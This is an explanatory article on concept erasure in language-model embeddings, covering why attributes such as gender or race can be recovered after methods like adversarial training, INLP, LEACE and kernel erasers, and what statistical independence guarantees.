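# Does concept erasure that achieves statistical independence withstand later probing?

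## What does independence mean, and why should it stop every later probe?

Concept erasure edits the vectors that a neural network computes from its input, so that a classifier can no longer recover a chosen attribute from them. A language model such as BERT turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, which other programs use to sort documents, screen job applications or filter posts. The list often carries attributes that should play no part in the task, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Researchers erase such attributes to make decisions fairer, to protect privacy, and to learn how far a model's behaviour depends on them. Early methods hid an attribute only from linear classifiers, the simplest kind. Newer ones aim at full statistical independence between the edited vectors and the attribute, which would prevent any classifier from recovering the attribute from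 those vectors alone, regardless of its size or training. This guarantee follows from definitions and a few short proofs, but whether any method achieves independence has to be tested by experiment.

### Gender in the Bias in Bios biographies

Much of the evidence on text comes from a single dataset. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) gathered 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each describes a person in one of 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 people) to rapper (1,406). The task is to predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which states the occupation. For example, a classifier has to infer that someone is a nurse from later sentences about her degree and work with patients. The team labeled gender using the pronouns in each text and acknowledged that this binary label is a simplification.

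They also tried to reduce gender bias by deleting gendered words: first names, pronouns, and titles such as *Mr* and *Ms*. For each occupation, they then compared the shares of women and men whom a classifier placed correctly. With the gendered words present, the gap between those shares correlated with the proportion of women in the occupation at 0.82 to 0.86 across three types of classifier. Without those words, the correlations were still 0.71 to 0.74. The remaining words evidently still carry information about gender, so deleting a list of words won't remove it all. Concept erasure therefore changes the vector that represents the text.

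The model represents each biography as a vector, X, which has 768 numbers for BERT. The concept, C, is the labelled attribute to remove, here gender. An eraser is a function that takes X and returns an erased representation, Z. It may learn from gender labels during training, but in use it receives only X. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) includes this condition in its problem statement so that the eraser also works on people whose gender nobody has recorded.

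A probe is a classifier trained to predict the concept from representations. A test of erasure should use a new probe, trained from scratch on the biographies' erased vectors after the eraser is frozen. A classifier that took part in the eraser's training provides much weaker evidence, since the eraser may work only against that classifier.

Accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) set chance at the share of the most common class, which is the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts that class. In their copy of Bias in Bios, 53.7% of the biographies describe men, so chance for gender is 53.7% rather than 50%. Leakage is the accuracy of a fresh probe above chance, in percentage points. Utility is the other information that survives erasure, and researchers usually measure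 it by how well a second classifier predicts occupation from Z. Professors make up about 30% of the biographies, so chance for occupation is about 30%.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use a split with the same proportions. On untouched vectors from BERT and two larger language models, their gender classifier was right at least 99.4% of the time, and their occupation classifier reached 80.5% on BERT's vectors. After erasure at one of their stronger settings, a fresh probe got gender right 54.67% of the time, a leakage of 0.97 points, while occupation accuracy was 72.3%. They also describe gender accuracy of around 56%, a leakage of 2.3 points, as "approximately random-chance", so it is worth checking the number whenever a paper reports erasure "at chance".

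An eraser that returns the same vector for every biography leaks nothing, but it is useless. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* therefore frames the problem as removing the concept while keeping as much information about X as possible. It measures utility as the information Z retains about X, regardless of the task.

Two further datasets come up repeatedly, both drawn from a corpus of tweets that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. In DIAL-Sentiment, the task is to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the concept is a race label whose larger class contains 63.07% of the tweets. In DIAL-Mention, the task is to tell whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept is the same kind of race label, split evenly. The label is based on dialect, African-American or Standard American English, and Simai and colleagues caution that it is a proxy rather than self-reported.

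### Two ways to define independence

Picture the erased vectors of all the men in the population as one cloud of points and those of all the women as another. Z is independent of C when the two clouds follow the same distribution. Equal averages are not enough: spread, shape, the correlations between coordinates and the density in every corner must all agree. In symbols, for every region A of the space and every value c of the concept,

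P(Z in A | C = c) = P(Z in A).

The second definition goes through mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another:

I(Z;C) = H(C) − H(C|Z).

The entropy H(C) is the uncertainty about a person's gender before seeing the vector. With a split of 53.7 to 46.3, it is 0.996 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit of a fair coin. H(C|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the vector. The difference between them, I(Z;C), is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Z and C are independent. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* defines perfect erasure as I(Z;C) = 0, which is therefore equivalent to defining it as independence.

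Linear guardedness is a much weaker condition than independence. It requires only that no linear probe achieve a lower loss than the best constant prediction, which Belrose and colleagues showed is equivalent to the classes having the same average vector. In an invented example, an eraser reduces each biography to one number, which is 0 for every man and either −1 or +1, in equal proportions, for the women. Both averages are 0. Any weight on the number increases the loss of logistic regression, the standard linear probe, so training sets the weight to zero and the probe predicts the class shares for everybody. Yet squaring the number separates the two groups perfectly, and Z carries all 0.996 bits. Even a hand-placed cut-off that classifies anyone above one half as a woman would be right for about 77% of people, because the linear guarantee covers the loss that training minimises and does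 not extend to accuracy.

Nonlinear guardedness removes the restriction on the form of the probe and requires that no probe of any kind beat the best constant prediction. Independence guarantees this, as proved below. Simai and colleagues use the term slightly differently. Their "perfect nonlinear guardedness" requires independence and also that Z keep as much information about X as any independent representation could.

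### Why no function of Z can recover the concept

Suppose that Z is independent of C, and let g be any function of Z: a network with fixed weights, a nearest-neighbour rule, a lookup table of astronomical size. Choose a set B of possible outputs, and let A be the set of all vectors that g sends into B. Then g(Z) falls in B exactly when Z falls in A, and so

P(g(Z) in B | C = c) = P(Z in A | C = c) = P(Z in A) = P(g(Z) in B).

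The output of g has the same distribution for men as for women. This is true however deep, large or sophisticated g is, because the argument does not depend on any property of g.

Now let the output be a prediction of gender, and let q be the share of biographies predicted to be "male". Because prediction and truth are independent, the accuracy is 0.537q + 0.463(1 − q). This is largest at q = 1, so the best possible probe predicts "male" every time and scores 53.7%, which is exactly chance.

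The proof also applies to a fresh probe that learns from labelled examples of Z. The probe's weights are fixed before anyone tests it on a new biography, and they came from other people's data, so the proof still holds conditional on those weights. It also covers a committee of probes, a probe that uses its own randomness, and an opponent who knows the eraser's code and parameters, because anything that opponent computes from the erased vector is still a function of that vector.

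The same reasoning has a quantitative form, the data processing inequality:

I(g(Z);C) ≤ I(Z;C).

We can write the information that Z and g(Z) jointly give about C in two ways. It equals I(Z;C) plus whatever g(Z) adds once Z is known, which is zero. It also equals I(g(Z);C) plus whatever Z adds once g(Z) is known, which cannot be negative. Therefore I(g(Z);C) cannot exceed I(Z;C), which means that computation on Z can expose, concentrate or discard information about C but cannot create it.

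The inequality also applies to the eraser, since Z is a function of X. If an eraser only scrambles vectors by a reversible rule, then X is also a function of Z, so the inequality holds in both directions and Z carries exactly as much information about gender as X does. Akbari and colleagues note of their own method that a deterministic map that only shuffles samples across the two groups may be invertible, and that real erasure requires the two distributions to match.

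The proof holds only if the probe receives nothing relevant to the concept except Z, and the people it is used on come from the population in which independence holds.

### When independence is only approximate

Training on finite data will rarely bring I(Z;C) to exactly zero, so the useful question is how much a small remainder allows. Take two classes of equal size, with distributions p₀ and p₁ over erased vectors. The best possible probe looks up, for each vector, which class is denser there, and answers accordingly. Its accuracy is

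1/2 + TV/2,

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the total absolute difference between p₀ and p₁. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

Mutual information caps this distance. With equal classes, I(Z;C) is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another) from p₀ and p₁ to the mixture halfway between them. Pinsker's inequality states that such a divergence, in nats, is at least twice the squared total variation distance. A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Each class lies at distance TV/2 from the halfway mixture, so I is at least 2(TV/2)², or TV²/2. Turned round,

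TV ≤ √(2I), with I in nats.

If 0.01 bits of information remain, a probe can reach at most about 56% accuracy. This limit comes from converting 0.01 bits to 0.00693 nats, doubling that to get 0.01386, taking the square root to get 0.118, and adding half of that to one half, which gives 0.559. With 0.001 bits, the maximum is about 52%.

The argument extends from two equal classes to any number of classes of any size. For a given erased vector, the probability of any class can exceed its overall share by at most the total variation distance between the class probabilities given that vector and the overall shares. Averaging over vectors and applying Pinsker's inequality again shows that the leakage, as a fraction, is at most √(I/2). The last column gives the resulting ceilings for gender in Bias in Bios.

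| Information left in Z (bits) | Highest accuracy, two equal classes | Upper bound for gender in Bias in Bios (chance 53.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.6% | 72.3% |
| 0.01 | 55.9% | 59.6% |
| 0.001 | 51.9% | 55.6% |
| 0.0001 | 50.6% | 54.3% |

Because the bound scales with the square root of the remaining information, removing 99% of that information lowers the permitted leakage only tenfold. This is one reason the last few points of leakage are so hard to remove. The bound also gives the minimum information implied by a probe's accuracy. If the 56% gender accuracy that Simai and colleagues count as near chance holds in the population, Z must carry at least 0.0015 bits about gender, and possibly much more.

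Mutual information is an average, so it can hide very unequal exposure. For example, two erasers might each leave 0.01 bits of information about a balanced concept. The first shifts the odds slightly for everybody, so the best probe is right about 56% of the time, and never with high confidence. The second hides the concept completely for 99% of people and fully reveals it for the other 1%. Overall accuracy under the second is only 50.5%, which looks better, but in a set of 100,000 people it reveals the concept with certainty for 1,000 of them. The second eraser may be acceptable for a fairness audit, but it is plainly unacceptable for privacy.

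### Three claims that are easy to run together

Papers on erasure describe Z and C as "independent" based on three very different claims. The first is that Z and C are independent across the whole population, meaning all the biographies the model might ever be given. The theorem applies only if this claim is true. The second is that some measure of dependence was low on a sample. The usual measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a kernel-based score that many erasers minimise in training. The third is that a particular probe, trained in a particular way, scored at chance on a particular set of held-out vectors.

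With a suitable kernel, the population value of HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Training only lowers an estimate of that value, and the two are easy to confuse. Akbari and colleagues write that their eraser drives HSIC towards zero, which they call equivalent to independence, and they conclude from a series of failed probes that it achieves full erasure. Simai and colleagues are more careful. Their theorems describe representations that already satisfy independence, and they state that training on finite samples may not achieve it.

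If Z and C are independent in the population, a dependence score on fresh data should be low and every fresh probe should score at chance, up to sampling noise, but these results would not prove independence. A single fresh probe that reliably beats chance on held-out data therefore refutes independence, no matter how many other probes have failed or how low the training score went. The data must be held out because a flexible probe can memorise its training labels even when the vectors contain no information about them.

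Whether a probe reliably beats chance depends on the size of the test set. The original Bias in Bios test set has 99,335 biographies, and at that size the standard error of a gender accuracy near 54% is about 0.16 points. A leakage of 0.97 points would be six standard errors above chance, too far to attribute to luck. With 2,000 biographies, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the same leakage would be indistinguishable from chance. Even a reliable leakage of 0.97 points can correspond to as little as 0.0003 bits of information, so an eraser can fail the test for exact independence and still have removed nearly all the information about gender.

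A probe at chance proves far less, because the probe may be at fault. When Akbari and colleagues tested a simplified version of their own eraser on the biographies, their neural-network probes scored at chance. But a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, predicted gender from the same erased vectors with about 80% accuracy. The neural networks matched that accuracy once the team compressed the vectors to fewer dimensions and trained them again. The compression was a function of Z, so by the data processing inequality it cannot have added information about gender. The first networks had failed to learn information that was already in the vectors.

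Accuracy can also miss information about the concept, even with a perfect probe. In DIAL-Sentiment, 63.07% of the tweets are in Standard American English. Suppose an eraser sorted them into two equal piles, with African-American English making up 24.9% of one and 49% of the other. Z would then carry about 0.046 bits about the label, more than four times the amount that produced the 56% ceiling for a balanced concept. Yet Standard American English would be the better guess in both piles, so the best possible accuracy would be 63.07%, exactly chance. Scoring the probe's assigned probabilities by logarithmic loss would reveal the difference, because the best constant prediction has an expected loss of H(C), the best probe has H(C|Z), and the gap between them is I(Z;C).

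## Why did concepts that earlier methods had erased come back?

From 2016 onwards, researchers published a series of erasure methods that passed the tests their designers had chosen. Other classifiers then recovered much of the erased concept, sometimes in the same paper. In each case, it helps to know what quantity the method optimised and which probe recovered the concept.

### Adversarial training

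Adversarial training hides a concept while a network is still learning its task. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried it on tweets. Their encoder, a small recurrent network, turned each tweet into a vector, which went to two classifiers. One predicted the task label, such as whether the tweet was happy or sad. The other, called the adversary, predicted the author's race. Training adjusted the adversary to reduce its own error, while it adjusted the encoder and the task classifier to minimise

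L(task) − λ L(adversary),

where L is the cross-entropy loss and λ sets how strongly the encoder works against the adversary.

The tweets were balanced by race, so chance was 50%. After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, which looks like complete erasure. The two researchers then froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%. On another 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. The pattern held for two other concepts, gender and age. The adversary always finished near 50%, but fresh probes did better:

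| Task and concept | Leakage without an adversary (points) | Leakage after adversarial training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 14.5 | 6.0 |
| Mention, race | 21.5 | 13.1 |
| Mention, gender | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Mention, age | 9.4 | 7.3 |

For gender and age, adversarial training removed less than a quarter of the leakage.

The lowest cross-entropy any classifier can achieve when predicting a concept C from a representation Z is H(C|Z), the uncertainty about C that remains once Z is known. If the adversary always achieved this minimum, raising its loss to H(C) would make Z and C independent. But a real adversary's loss is only an upper bound on H(C|Z), so it can rise while H(C|Z) stays the same.

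For example, suppose an encoder stores race as the sign of a single coordinate. Once the adversary learns that positive means one group, the encoder swaps the signs. The adversary is wrong until it relearns the rule, and then the encoder swaps them back. The adversary's accuracy hovers around one half, even though the coordinate reveals race the whole time. A new probe trained on the frozen encoder learns the rule easily because the rule no longer changes.

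Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The tweets that at least nine of the ten probes classified consistently contained rarer words than the tweets on which the probes split evenly. The researchers suggest that rare words received too few updates during training to lose their association with one group.

They also tried to strengthen the adversary by widening it from 300 hidden units to as many as 8,000, increasing λ, and training against several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the leakage of race in the sentiment task from 6.0 to 4.8 points, but with ten the network could no longer learn the main task. An adversary with 5,000 hidden units left 10.2 points of leakage for age, more than the 9.4 points with no adversary. They advised disregarding the adversary's score and checking the vectors with a separately trained classifier.

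### Word vectors and the gender direction

Word embeddings are simpler because they assign one fixed vector to each word in a vocabulary. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a word's gender bias as its projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They set this projection to zero for words such as "nurse" that are not gendered by definition. Two years later, Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in the last coordinate, which users could then drop. Both methods greatly reduced bias as measured by the projection, which is what they had targeted.

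In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether the rest of each vector still revealed the deleted number. They took the 5,000 words that had originally leaned most strongly towards either gender and trained a support vector machine on 1,000 of them. It predicted the original lean of the other 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy for Bolukbasi's vectors and 96.5% for Zhao's, compared with 98.3% and 98.7% before debiasing. A clustering algorithm that received no gender labels sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two groups, which matched gender for 92.5% of the words with Bolukbasi's vectors and 85.6% with Zhao's.

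Gender bias could still be recovered from a word's neighbours. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so a classifier can infer its original bias from them. The experiment used the most strongly biased words, so the accuracies would probably be lower across the whole vocabulary. Even so, removing one direction clearly left most of the gender information in the words tested.

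### Linear erasure, from INLP to LEACE

One response was to learn the directions from data and keep removing them until none remained. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) did this in *Null It Out* with Iterative Nullspace Projection, or INLP. For a concept with two classes, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, which gives a weight vector w.
2. Remove the part of every representation that lies along w, by replacing x with x − (w·x)w/(w·w). The classifier now gives the same output for every input.
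3. Train a new linear classifier on the result and repeat until no linear classifier beats chance.

After 35 rounds of erasure on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Learning which directions to remove worked better than choosing them by hand. Linear accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions chosen by hand from pairs such as "woman" and "man".

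INLP passed some of the tests that the earlier methods had failed, but not all of them. Clusters no longer matched gender, but words for professions still had neighbours with a similar original gender lean. The correlation between a profession's lean and that of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. A support vector machine with the same kind of kernel that Gonen and Goldberg had used scored at chance, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. Akbari and colleagues later saw the reverse on biographies, where neural networks failed and a support vector machine succeeded, so neither type of probe can replace the other. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had promised protection only from linear classifiers, and they warn that INLP does not protect attributes from nonlinear ones.

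INLP also removes more than it needs to. For BERT's 768-number vectors, the team used 300 classifiers, and occupation accuracy on Bias in Bios fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the loop with a single formula based on the equivalence between linear guardedness and equal class averages.

If all classes have the same average, a linear predictor can do no better than a constant. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, moving every point to its class average never increases the predictor's average loss, and when those averages are equal, the predictor then gives every point the same prediction. Conversely, if zero weights are optimal for cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero there, which forces the class averages to be equal.

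LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the overall average. The matrix W rescales the centred vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this removes at most one direction for a concept with two classes. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than chance.

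Equal averages can still hide a perfect code. Place four equally common points at the corners of a square:

| Class | Points |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) |
| B | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |

Both classes have their average at (0, 0), so LEACE would leave all four points unchanged. No straight line separates the classes, and logistic regression would learn weights of zero. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every point in A and −1 for every point in B, so a probe that multiplies them is always right. Z therefore carries one full bit of information about the class. This arrangement is called the XOR pattern.

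*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that the linear guarantee covers neither accuracy nor AUROC. AUROC measures how often a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Suppose every man scores 0, a third of the women score 2, and the rest of the women score −1. Both groups average 0, but the woman ranks below the man in two out of three pairs.

On Bias in Bios, Belrose and colleagues used only logistic regression to test whether LEACE had erased gender, and its accuracy fell to chance. Occupation accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women's and men's rates of correct placement, combined across occupations, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the occupation classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE makes the average vectors for women and men equal over all biographies, but they can still differ among nurses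 or among surgeons. The INLP team had anticipated this problem and, in their own biography experiments, trained each gender classifier on a single, randomly chosen occupation.

Linear erasure might still be enough to stop an existing model from using a concept. Belrose and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks encode many features in linear subspaces. If so, removing the linear part could stop the model from using the concept even if a nonlinear probe could still find it. But linear erasure doesn't protect against somebody who trains a new nonlinear classifier. Belrose and colleagues also conjecture that protecting against nonlinear classifiers in general, without destroying other information, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could hold the concept in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to find it before removing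 it.

### Erasing inside a kernel space

Kernel methods offered a way to extend linear erasure to nonlinear patterns. A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors, and its value equals the inner product of two much longer feature vectors, which never have to be computed explicitly. A linear method applied to those longer vectors can therefore remove nonlinear patterns from the original ones.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) took this approach to binary gender in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*. They looked for a single kernel space that contained all the information about gender, so that erasing it there would be enough, but found none. Their preprint, *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), reports that the method protected against an adversary with the same type of kernel, but not against different nonlinear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues describe the same weakness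 in kernel-based erasers more generally.

The XOR pattern shows why. For two coordinates, the kernel (1 + x·y)² corresponds to six features:

1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂.

The averages of classes A and B differ only in the last feature, the product x₁x₂, which identifies the class. A linear eraser applied to these features removes the product. The class averages are then equal, so no linear probe on the features can beat a constant prediction. But x₁ and x₂ remain as separate features, and a probe that multiplies them recovers the class every time.

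Akbari and colleagues point out that kernel erasers, which erase linearly in a feature space, guard only against linear probes in that space. A probe can still apply a further nonlinear function to the same features. They add that the approach would guarantee independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian. Averages and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so it cannot contain hidden XOR-like patterns.

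### Rate-distortion erasers

FaRM, which Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi published in 2022, and its successor KRaM use a neural network as the eraser and train it with a measure from data compression. In *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) start from an estimate of how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors to a given precision ε:

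R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ).

Z is a table of n vectors with d coordinates each, and ZZᵀ lists the inner products between all pairs. R(Z) grows as the vectors spread over more directions, so it acts as a measure of the volume they fill.

KRaM also uses a version, R(Z|K), that multiplies each inner product by a weight from a table K. For a concept with distinct classes, such as gender, the weight is 1 when two people share a label and 0 otherwise. The formula then splits into a separate storage cost for each class, added together. The network learns to maximise

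R(Z|K) − λ|R(Z) − b|,

where b is the volume of the original vectors. The first term pushes members of the same class apart, and the second keeps the total volume roughly constant. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues explain why it needs both. If the total volume can grow, the classes may spread out and still be separable by a curved boundary. If it shrinks, all the vectors crowd together and lose their other information. With the volume fixed, the classes have to spread into each other's territory. FaRM uses the same measure of volume but handles only distinct classes, while KRaM can also erase continuous concepts.

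This objective does detect the XOR pattern. Each class lies along its own diagonal of the square, and the two diagonals are at right angles. For a given total volume, this arrangement gives the lowest possible value of R(Z|K).

The objective cannot detect some other patterns. A standard determinant identity lets us replace ZZᵀ with ZᵀZ, whose entries are sums of products of two coordinates. The score therefore depends on each class only through its size and the averages of those products. For example, eight points could lie on a unit circle, with class A at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and class B halfway between them. In both classes, x₁² and x₂² each average one half and x₁x₂ averages zero, so the objective gives these points the same score as two classes that share all eight positions equally. Yet (x₁x₂)² is 0 throughout class A and ¼ throughout class B, so a nonlinear probe can classify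 every point correctly. Training may not produce this exact pattern, but the objective would not penalise it.

### A retest with other probes

Akbari and colleagues tested five earlier methods on BERT's vectors: INLP, FaRM, KRaM, an adversarial method called AdS, and a kernel method called kSAL. They trained ten fresh probes on each set of erased vectors and kept the highest accuracy. Seven were support vector machines with different settings, and three were runs of a neural network with two hidden layers. They did this both for BERT as released, with its weights frozen, and after fine-tuning it on the task. The table gives the leakage of whichever earlier method came closest to chance:

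| Dataset and concept | Chance | Fine-tuned BERT (points above chance) | Frozen BERT (points above chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention, race | 50% | 12 | 12 |
| DIAL-Sentiment, race | 63.07% | 13 | 9 |
| Bias in Bios, gender | 53.7% | 14 | 8 |

For the biographies, these gaps mean that a probe could still identify gender about 68% of the time after fine-tuning and 62% without it. The inequality linking leakage to information implies that the vectors retained at least 0.057 bits about gender with fine-tuning and 0.018 bits without it, and perhaps far more.

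The comparison comes from a team promoting its own eraser, Obliviator, so an independent group might have tuned the older methods better. Taking the best of ten probes also inflates the score slightly, but on a test set the size of the one for Bias in Bios, that effect should be a few tenths of a point, far less than 8 points. Even with their leakage, the older methods did not always preserve utility. On vectors from GPT-2, another language model, FaRM and KRaM reduced occupation accuracy almost to chance.

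### The condition that all of them left incomplete

These failures share a mathematical cause. Z is independent of C exactly when every bounded function f of Z has the same average in every class:

E[f(Z) | C = c] = E[f(Z)] for every f and every c.

Each earlier method imposed some version of this condition on a limited set of functions. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied it to the projection onto one direction, LEACE to all linear functions, kernel erasers to a fixed list of features, and the rate-distortion objective to products of pairs of coordinates. Adversarial training targeted whatever function the adversary was computing at that moment. Erasure would therefore appear successful when tested with the same functions the eraser used, but a probe that could learn a different function could still recover the concept.

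## Can a concept that is cleanly separable be made independent at all?

A concept is separable when its classes occupy regions of the representation space with little or no overlap. Gender in the biographies comes close, since a classifier could predict it from the original vectors almost without error. An eraser can make such a concept independent only by giving people of different classes the same output. In theory this is always possible, and for a concept with two classes it need not lose more than one bit of information. In practice, someone has to decide which man's vector to merge with which woman's, using only a finite sample of each.

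### Why the eraser has to merge points

The data processing inequality implies that an invertible eraser leaves all the information about the concept in Z. Rotating the vectors, stretching them or shifting them by a fixed amount therefore removes none of that information, even if it lowers a particular probe's accuracy.

Suppose X completely determines the concept and Z can take only finitely many values. If only women's biographies produced a particular value, that value would reveal gender, so independence requires every value to come from at least one biography of each gender.

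The same reasoning gives the minimum loss. If Z is independent of the concept, someone who sees Z still has H(C) bits of uncertainty about the concept. Seeing X would remove that uncertainty, so they must also have at least H(C) bits of uncertainty about X. The eraser must therefore discard at least H(C) bits, which is 0.996 bits for gender in Bias in Bios.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives a more general bound, which also covers classes that overlap. (The paper writes A for the concept, which is C here.) The chain rule for mutual information gives

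I(Z;X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C) − I(Z;C|X).

The first term on the right is zero because Z is independent of C. The last is zero because the eraser receives only X, so Z cannot tell us anything about C that X does not. What remains is I(Z;X|C), which cannot exceed H(X|C). Hence

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|C).

The smallest possible loss is H(X) − H(X|C), which equals I(X;C), the information that X originally contained about the concept. Independence therefore requires losing less information when the classes overlap.

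### An edit that could be undone

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues tested the argument about invertible maps, using toxicity as the concept. They ran prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings with toxicity scores, through the language model Qwen2.5-7B and took the final-layer vector at the last token. Prompts scoring at least 0.5 counted as toxic and those scoring at most 0.25 as non-toxic. They dropped the rest and balanced the two classes, so chance accuracy was 50%.

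They then applied three published edits that steer a model away from toxic text. Mean matching shifts vectors by the difference between the class averages, activation addition adds a fixed direction, and MiMiC matches both the averages and the covariances. All three edits are affine (they multiply a vector by a matrix, add a constant, or both) and invertible. The researchers trained fresh probes on the edited vectors, applied the inverse of each edit, and trained fresh probes again.

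| Edit | Toxicity accuracy on edited vectors | Accuracy after inverting the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean matching | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Activation addition | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MiMiC | 71.3% | 84.9% |

The probes reached 86.8% on untouched vectors and, at first, 71.3% on vectors edited with MiMiC. When the prompts were clustered into 20 topics, a prompt's topic alone predicted its toxicity 71.4% of the time. Applying a one-to-one inverse cannot add information, so the first probe of the edited vectors had missed 13.6 points of accuracy that were available all along. The edit had looked ideal because that probe's score was so close to the topic baseline, as if only what the topic reveals about toxicity remained. By the inequality that links leakage to information, the edited vectors held at least 0.35 bits about toxicity, whereas the first score implied only 0.13.

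The other two rows need caution, because no function of the original vector alone can let a probe predict toxicity better than the best possible probe on that vector. Either the probe on untouched vectors was far from the best possible, or the edits changed the vectors of toxic and non-toxic prompts differently and so added information about the label. The second explanation seems more likely, because a true inverse should have brought every row back to about 86.8%. The conclusion about MiMiC holds either way, because it requires only that the inverse be one-to-one.

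Lacking an inverse does not guarantee independence either. The team's own method, a conditional autoencoder that passes each vector through a 512-number bottleneck, has no inverse, yet probes still read toxicity from its output 77.1% of the time.

### What a perfect eraser could keep

Merging can work without further loss. In an invented example, there are eight equally likely biographies, one woman's and one man's for each of four occupations: nurse, surgeon, teacher and lawyer. Identifying a biography takes 3 bits, and gender accounts for one of them. The eraser maps both nurses to 1, both surgeons to 2, both teachers to 3 and both lawyers to 4. Each output has probability one quarter for both women and men, so Z is independent of gender. Z still carries 2 bits about X, which equals the bound H(X|C).

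*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* calls a map of this kind a perfect erasure function. It maps the members of each class one-to-one onto a common set of outputs, so that each output has the same probability in every class. For a deterministic map to reach the bound, the classes must have the same list of probabilities, in any order. The paper assumes that X has finitely many possible values and that no value occurs in two classes, so X always determines which class's map to use.

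It also asks how much information about the concept has to remain if we insist on keeping more of X. The erasure funnel, written ε(u), is the smallest achievable I(Z;C) among erasers that keep at least u bits about X. The paper takes two limits on it from earlier work on privacy:

max{0, u − H(X|C)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(X;C)/H(X).

The upper limit corresponds to a crude eraser that releases X unchanged some of the time and a blank otherwise. In the example, keeping 2 bits this way would leave two thirds of a bit about gender, whereas pairing leaves none. Beyond 2 bits, the lower limit rises by one bit about gender for every further bit kept about X.

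Counting bits does not tell us whether the pairs make sense. Suppose the eraser pairs the female nurse with the male surgeon, the female surgeon with the male teacher, the female teacher with the male lawyer, and the female lawyer with the male nurse. Z is still independent of gender and still carries 2 bits about X, so this pairing is also optimal under the theory. But each output now leaves two equally likely occupations, so Z keeps only 1 of the 2 bits about occupation.

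### When the classes do not match

In a second example, each class has two items, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 in the first class and 0.7 and 0.3 in the second. A deterministic eraser can give an output a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1 in the first class, and 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1 in the second. Only 0 and 1 are in both lists, so the only deterministic eraser that achieves independence gives all four items the same output, which retains no information about them.

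Randomizing the output avoids this problem. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* connects each class to a common output distribution Q by a minimum entropy coupling. A coupling is a joint distribution with two given marginals, here the class's probabilities and Q. The coupling with the lowest entropy makes the output as informative as possible about the original item. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits. With Q set to (0.5, 0.5), the first class passes through unchanged and keeps 1 bit. In the second class, the item with probability 0.7 has to be split between the two outputs, and 0.40 bits remain. If the classes are equally common, Z carries 0.70 bits about X on average, below the bound of 0.94.

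The paper treats the bound as unattainable when the class probabilities differ, but its argument assumes a deterministic map. A randomised eraser with three outputs reaches the bound in this example:

| Output | Probability in both classes | Source in the first class | Source in the second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | The first item, always | The 0.7 item, five times in seven |
| 2 | 0.2 | The second item, two times in five | The 0.7 item, two times in seven |
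| 3 | 0.3 | The second item, three times in five | The 0.3 item, always |

Within a class, each output comes from exactly one item, so H(X|Z,C) is zero and Z keeps the full 0.94 bits. The same construction works for any finite number of items and classes. We lay each class's probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, and cut the line wherever any class has a boundary. Each piece becomes one output and lies within a single item's interval in every class.

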